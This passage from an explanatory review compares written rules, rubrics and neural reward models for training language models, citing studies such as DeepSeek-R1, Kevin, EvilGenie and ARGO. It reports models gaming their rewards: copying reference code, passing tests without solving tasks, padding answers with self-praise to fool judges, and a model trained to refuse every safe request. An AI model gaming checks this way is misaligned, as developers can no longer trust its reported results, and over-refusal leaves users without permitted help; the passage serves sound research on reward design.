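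The human ratings caused problems that a written rule would have avoided. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add refusals to the data by hand to get a usable baseline. In another experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere.

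But how well the rules worked depended heavily on the model that applied them. Given the same written statements, the smallest grader judged them correctly 44% of the time on examples that the researchers had labelled, and the largest did so 94% of the time.

Mu and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the crowd studies. On a smaller language model, they kept the features but replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones they chose themselves. The F1 score was 94.1 with the fitted weights, 93.1 with the hand-set weights, and 92.9 with the hand-set weights multiplied by ten. Each score has a standard error of nearly one point, so fitting the weights made little difference on this measure.

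Fitting the weights made much more difference to style. With fitted weights, 77% of refusals had the intended form, compared with 3% for the small hand-set weights and 68% for the large ones. This is probably because the fitting takes the neural reward's scores into account, while a person has to guess how large a rule's weight must be to outweigh them.

### Exact checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason. The reward for the first version, R1-Zero, combined two kinds of written rule with equal weight. One checked the final answer, against the known solution in maths or with test cases in programming, and the other checked the format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

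DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a neural reward model for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. They report this from experience, not from a controlled comparison, but it agrees with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimising against a neural reward eventually stops helping.

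Checking an answer can be difficult because the same value can take different forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or a sentence for one half. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares written and neural checkers in training a more recent model. The model's developers used written checks for logic, coding and following instructions. For science and maths questions, a neural checker led to scores 2.0% higher on average than a standard written maths checker. The neural checker judged only whether answers were correct, not their general quality.

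Occasional mistakes by a checker may not matter much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to trigger them.

*Kevin* (2025) gives examples of models exploiting a written check while being trained to write fast code for graphics processors. The check compared each program with a slower reference program. Small models often copied the reference, or wrote code that ran it when their own attempt failed. A stronger model optimised the trivial operations and left the most computationally demanding ones unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's ready-made operations.

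They think gaming appears mainly when a task is too hard for the model. If every honest attempt fails, only dishonest attempts earn a reward, so training reinforces them.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on other programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder problems, perhaps because those are also harder to cheat on successfully.

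*EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often fully trained coding agents game their tests. All the agents did so far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine of the 154 were ambiguous. The rate of gaming showed no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed the tests less, but *EvilGenie* notes that they may instead do so on harder problems.

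For tasks with a definite answer, a written check is adequate if it covers everything that makes an answer acceptable. Coding tests often don't, because a program can pass every test without doing what it is supposed to do. But when a developer discovers such a loophole, fixing it can be as simple as adding a rule, as in *Kevin*.

### Rubrics and how models game them

Most requests have no reference answer to grade against, and rubrics have become a standard way to train language models on them. In 2026, several teams studied how the models being trained exploit rubrics.

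*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The judge's biases include favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that assert their own quality. Unlike noise, these biases don't average out over many answers, so a policy can raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge overrates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. The developers responded by writing new criteria to counter this behaviour.

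A policy can also exploit the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which policies satisfied a rubric's criteria as written while the overall quality of their answers fell. A rubric reward can therefore have omissions, a typical fault of written rewards, and also give high marks by accident, a typical fault of neural rewards.

*DR Tulu* argues the opposite, that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's bias. Both claims can be true. A judge has less freedom in deciding whether an answer mentions a side effect than in deciding whether the answer is good, but training still pushes the model to exploit whatever freedom remains.

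*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked the problem with two judges, one that supplied the reward and a "gold" judge whose scores were not used in training. Their scores first rose together and then diverged, much as those of neural reward models and their gold standards do. The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. This raised the gold judge's scores by up to 3% on a set of hard health questions and up to 7% on research questions, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge is also a language model, so any bias the two judges share would go unnoticed.

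*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a neural network to write a rubric for each research question. Agents trained on the network's rubrics wrote better reports than agents trained on general rubrics written by people or on rubrics written by GPT-5. But the human-written rubrics had to cover every question, so the improvement may come more from tailoring the criteria to each question than from learning them.

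### Neural reward models on unfamiliar text

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts in reward models, similar to the walking direction that misled the networks at the Hotel. They trained the same model separately on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair of answers included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 95% when it has trained on the pair and 55% when it hasn't, the 40-point difference measures how much it memorised that pair.

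They then looked for features of the answers that predicted these probabilities. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written the answer. The reward models had learned to recognise and prefer the style of popular models. They could memorise exceptions in their training data, where people had chosen an answer from an unpopular model, but they usually got similar cases wrong outside that data.

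In the other dataset, all the answers to a prompt came from one model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They memorised choices by people with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics that would explain the memorisation.

In both datasets, reward models also gave too much weight to length and to whether the answer complied with the request. Features like these, together with information about the users and the data, explained 52% of the variation in a neural reward model's performance on held-out pairs in PRISM and 38% in the other dataset. A neural reward model may therefore contain something like Kim and Seo's first formulas, though no one chose the terms.

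These results are correlational. The main experiments used a small, 1-billion-parameter network, though a larger one gave the same conclusions. The test was also mild, because the held-out people came from the same datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models, which would be equivalent to a cross-scene test.

In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change by fitting reward models to one collection of comparisons and then optimising a policy on prompts from another. A larger reward model, trained on the second collection, provided the gold-standard score. Two published methods for preventing reward hacking each failed one of two tests. The gold-standard score fell with one method when the researchers picked the best of many answers, and with the other,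 which treats length separately, during reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues then added scores for named attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Their first attempt averaged an ordinary reward model with a separate attribute model. The gold score rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but the combination was worse than the ordinary model alone at picking the best of many answers. Good attribute labels are scarce, and the attribute model was too weak.

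The successful approach trained one network on both kinds of data, with one output for the overall preference and others for the attributes. This network had the highest gold scores in both tests. On RewardBench, the accuracy of its overall score rose from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000 comparisons, and from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000.

The overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Naming the attributes improved what the network learned, but the reward in use could still be a single unexplained number. This supports human-chosen structure during training, but it isn't evidence that a readable reward works better. Reward hacking was also less severe with a stronger network. With 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on the new prompts.

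Small design choices can matter even when nobody writes any attributes down. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types of reward model that can share the same network, data and training objective. An *explicit* reward model computes a score from the network's internal summary of the whole answer. An *implicit* one uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer's exact words:

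$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both types on six language models and found that which type generalised better depended on how the test data changed. The explicit type was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, while the implicit type did as well or better on maths and code.

They attribute this to the implicit type learning about particular words. Raising its score for "the meeting is at noon" may not raise its score for "we meet at twelve", and can lower it. The explicit type represents the two sentences similarly internally, so their scores tend to move together.

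They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit type performs poorly because it must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They trained both types to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time on new examples, slightly more often than the explicit one, yet it produced no correct routes.

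### Where no written reward has caught up

Mu and colleagues expected their rules to be hard to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggested using a neural reward to judge qualities such as coherence. DeepSeek's researchers also name writing as a task for which they can't build a reliable reward.

For general requests, they therefore trained two neural reward models for the final version of R1. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of good and bad answers across the dataset to keep the reward model from learning to prefer long ones. They trained the safety model on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

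They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. They used written checks for maths and code throughout.

| Test | R1-Zero (written checks only) | Before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

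Much of the improvement on general requests came before the final stage, from training that included examples of good answers. The final stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but under 2 on AIME. It used both written and neural rewards, so these gains can't all be attributed to the neural ones, although the written checks did not measure what AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure.

The ArenaHard gain should be discounted somewhat. DeepSeek's earlier model used ArenaHard's own prompt format to judge the pairs for the helpfulness reward, so the reward model may have partly learned to favour answers that the test's judge rates highly.

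## Does a readable reward get its errors caught?

A readable reward might be preferable because it stays accurate in new conditions, though the experiments so far support this only in some cases. Separately, its mistakes might be easier to find and fix, even if it makes as many as a neural network. It could make more and still be the safer choice if people reliably caught them before training.

Researchers have found real faults by reading learned rewards and by reading summaries of neural ones. But experts also overlook faults in rewards with only four numbers. None of the studies below gave some people a readable reward and others an opaque one to see who found more faults, so nobody knows how large the advantage is.

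### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write a very simple reward function. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

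The reward has one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true aim and one participant's attempt.

| State | True aim | One participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

With the participant's reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns 2.7 points on the way to the food and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns roughly 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way there. Staying at the water earns about 0.17 per step, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

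This reward gives more points for being hungry but not thirsty than for being thirsty but not hungry, although only hunger counts. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the reward will fail. Another participant's reward (−5, 15, 5 and 100, in the order of the table) has the same pattern, yet it worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. Spotting the mistake therefore takes a calculation like the one above.

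Of the 30 participants, 25 submitted a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. People usually failed because they judged how good each state was without working out how the points would add up over time. In their comments, 83% of participants ranked the states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned points accumulating. One participant remarked that rewarding the hungry-but-not-thirsty state was "not the way to go", yet Booth and colleagues list a reward by the same person that gives that state 0.5 points.

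Other faults can't be found by reading the reward's numbers. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy case, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. One person's discarded reward kept an agent fed for about 140 of every 1,000 training steps, while the submitted reward kept it fed for about 1 in 1,000 with the same algorithm. The participants may have chosen rewards that suited their own algorithms, which Booth and colleagues replaced with standard ones for this comparison. Even so, a reward that suits only one algorithm is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse it with another.

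The study covered one game, and nobody reviewed anyone else's reward, so a reviewer might have caught more errors. Booth and colleagues found the errors by computing the best policy for every arrangement of food and water. This check requires a world small enough to solve, but it doesn't require a readable reward and would work equally well on a reward computed by a neural network.

### Rewards learned as decision trees

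A *reward tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a car is less than 1.16 units from its goal, and gives a fixed number of points for each set of answers. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from people's choices between pairs of recorded runs. Their algorithm estimates each run's value, divides it evenly among the run's steps, and adds the tests that best separate good steps from bad ones. It then removes tests that contribute too little.

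They collected comparisons from 62 people for four simulated tasks. In two of them, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, agents trained on the learned trees did nearly as well as agents trained on comparisons generated from the true reward. In the other two, the agents learned the wrong behaviour.

One of the failures involved a car that had to reach a randomly placed goal. Some trained cars drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them. Bewley and Lecue found the reason by reading the tree. Its first two tests sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but later ones penalised leaving a narrow strip in front of the starting point. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recorded runs the goal was somewhere ahead. The algorithm had therefore built driving forward into the reward as if people preferred it, much as the pedestrian networks had learned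 the usual walking direction in their training scenes.

Bewley and Lecue ran another experiment with the spacecraft, in which one person gave feedback while the agent was still learning. The resulting tree rewarded being low at any speed, so the agent crashed. They repeated the experiment with the same amount of feedback spread over more of the training. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the agent landed more softly.

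This is the most complete example here of researchers finding a fault and removing it, but the readable tree was only partly responsible. They fixed the fault by changing how they collected feedback, not by editing the tree. They also knew the true reward, and the agent's falling score on it warned them of a problem before they read the tree.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance an agent loses when its learned reward is readable. They trained neural rewards and reward trees on 1,000 comparisons for each of three simulated flying tasks. In the table, 0 means the agent did as well as one given the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than chance. The figures are medians of ten runs.

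| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase an erratic aircraft | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The neural reward did slightly better on every task, but the researchers could inspect the trees. They examined the best tree for the chase, which had 17 possible scores. It correctly placed the altitude limit at 50 and gave low rewards below it. The researchers traced those rewards to 49 comparisons in which the preferred flight had stayed above the limit. The tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. One of the 17 scores was far too high, and it came from a single moment in one otherwise good flight.

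A neural reward doesn't allow an audit this detailed. But the researchers recognised 43.3 as wrong because they had written the true formula themselves. A pilot checking the tree would have to notice from experience that the threshold was too large. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, still used simulated judges, because collecting enough comparisons from real pilots would have been costly. The researchers also didn't correct the faulty scores and retrain the agent.

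### Opening a neural reward with a sparse autoencoder

Large reward models can't be reduced to 17 scores, but researchers can rebuild them so that the last step is readable. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around one:

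1. They ran 50 million pieces of text through a language model and recorded its activations halfway through the network, at the end of each piece.
2. They trained the autoencoder to expand each recording into 16 times as many features, keep only the strongest, and reconstruct the original from those. In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once.
3. They removed the second half of the language model and computed the reward directly from the features.
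4. They trained the reward's weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 comparisons between answers, without changing the autoencoder.
5. GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of it.

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, like the four-feature pedestrian rewards, except that nobody chose the features.

SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. Making the last step readable therefore didn't reduce accuracy on this test. The sum also equals the score exactly.

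The descriptions are less trustworthy. One feature with a positive weight has the label "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include a polite offer to answer further questions. If the feature partly detects polite endings, SARM is rewarding politeness under an ethics label. The same sentence about reusable computer code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the features match concepts people care about. Step 4 also changes the layers that feed the autoencoder, so a feature that had one clear meaning after step 2 may not keep it.

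To show that people can adjust the reward, Zhang, Shi and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. But those other scores combined bad answers to safety questions with answers to every other kind of question, so the distribution might not have shown a rise in the scores of some unsafe answers. They didn't use SARM to find an unknown fault, and they didn't train a language model on the edited reward.

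*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, mainly to train an accurate reward model with few resources. It selects 256 directions linked to good or bad answers, then passes the results through a small neural network. Readers can inspect the directions but can no longer read each one's contribution from a single weight.

Reading contributions from an ordinary reward model is riskier still, even though its score is also an exact sum of what each part of the network adds. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the parts that add most to the score also have the largest effect on it, by swapping each part's output between a good and a bad answer and measuring how the score changed. Over about 695 pairs of answers for each of two widely used reward models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. A likely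 reason is that later parts of the network compensate for a change in an earlier one. SARM avoids this problem because only the sum comes after its features, but the reason a feature became active is still hidden in the layers before it.

### A written imitation of a reward model

A team at OpenAI left the reward model as it was and looked for a written rubric that would reproduce its choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call their method ARGO. One language model writes candidate rubrics. A second one, the judge, uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's:

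$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{reward model}} \,\|\, P_{\text{judge with rubric}})\big]$$

Here each $P$ is the probability of preferring the first answer to the second. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics that score well, and ARGO rewrites its instructions using what worked in the previous round.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on two groups of people, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. In the rubric for the ordinary users' reward model, concrete results ranked above accuracy and were valued "even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident, affirming tone. Training a language model on such a reward could make it flatter people and invent facts.

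The rubric for a reward model that judged web page design gave most weight to content and appearance and less to whether the page worked. The researchers found a matching example in which the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though its buttons were broken. This is a real fault in a neural reward, and a designer could act on the rubric's explanation of it.

But ARGO's best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model agreed with it on only about 76% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreements may be close calls, but many could come from faults that the rubrics leave out. Rare faults are especially likely to be missing. If a reward model wrongly rewards a trick that appears in one pair in a thousand, a rubric that omits the trick loses at most 0.1 percentage points of agreement. That is far too little to affect the search, but a model trained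 on the reward could still learn to exploit the trick.

A rubric can also match a reward model's choices for the wrong reasons. If the model just scores longer answers higher, and longer answers are usually more complete, a rubric that scores completeness will agree with it most of the time. Testing answers that are long but incomplete would show whether the model is scoring length or completeness.

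The rubrics that agreed best were also less explicit. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had detailed rules, such as a cap on the score of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones dropped most of these rules and let the judge decide how to combine the criteria. Agreement rose, but the judge's network now made part of the decision that the readable text had previously specified.

ARGO has helped people find faults, but nobody has yet shown that editing its rubrics can fix one. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether editing a rubric would remove an unwanted preference from a model trained on it. They propose testing this by changing the rubric, training on the judge that uses it, and checking whether the behaviour changes without causing new problems.

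### Does a score measure what its label says?

Some reward models give named scores directly. The best known, ArmoRM, comes from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It rates an answer on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a second network weights the ratings according to the question. A wrong label can do harm, because a reader who sees a high score for "correctness" may stop checking.

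A natural test is to change one quality of an answer and see which score changes. *RM-Bench* (2024) gave short and long versions of right and wrong answers to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. In simpler cases, each score tracked the quality it was named for. In maths and code, the model missed subtle differences between right and wrong answers, so the correctness score was unreliable in the subjects where correctness is easiest to define. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a reward model on both named attributes and overall preferences, report a similar fault in a model trained on attributes alone. It gave paired answers different scores for complexity and verbosity when the scores should have been alike.

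A more recent model did better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, trained one network to give five scores, including accuracy, clarity and coverage, and used their plain average as the reward. They damaged answers in one respect at a time, and each score fell most when the damage was to the quality it was meant to measure. This is good evidence that the five scores measure different things. But the network learned to score from ratings by two other language models, one of which had also drafted the criteria. "Accuracy" here therefore means whatever those two models rate as accurate, and the network would learn any mistake they share.

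Human ratings aren't a firm standard either. In HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings that developers use to train reward models, *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single person's helpfulness rating at 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the other raters.

Walking speed, by contrast, can be checked against known values. The Bordeaux team measured an average preferred speed of 1.29 m/s, Helbing and Molnár used 1.34, and the energy formula for walking gives 1.33. These figures came from different methods and lie within 4% of each other. If a fitted crowd model produced a desired speed of 2.5 m/s, an engineer would know at once that something had gone wrong. The engineer couldn't check a weight of 2.5 on helpfulness this way, because there is no outside measurement to compare it with.

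Some parameters of a crowd model are harder to check. Modellers can't measure the strength of a social force directly, so they have to infer it from how people move. The body radius of 0.163 m that suited one crowded scene in Lyon partly reflects how much contact people tolerated there. Modellers could still find out that this number is not just a measure of body size by measuring people's bodies, whereas the only way to check a helpfulness score is to ask more people.
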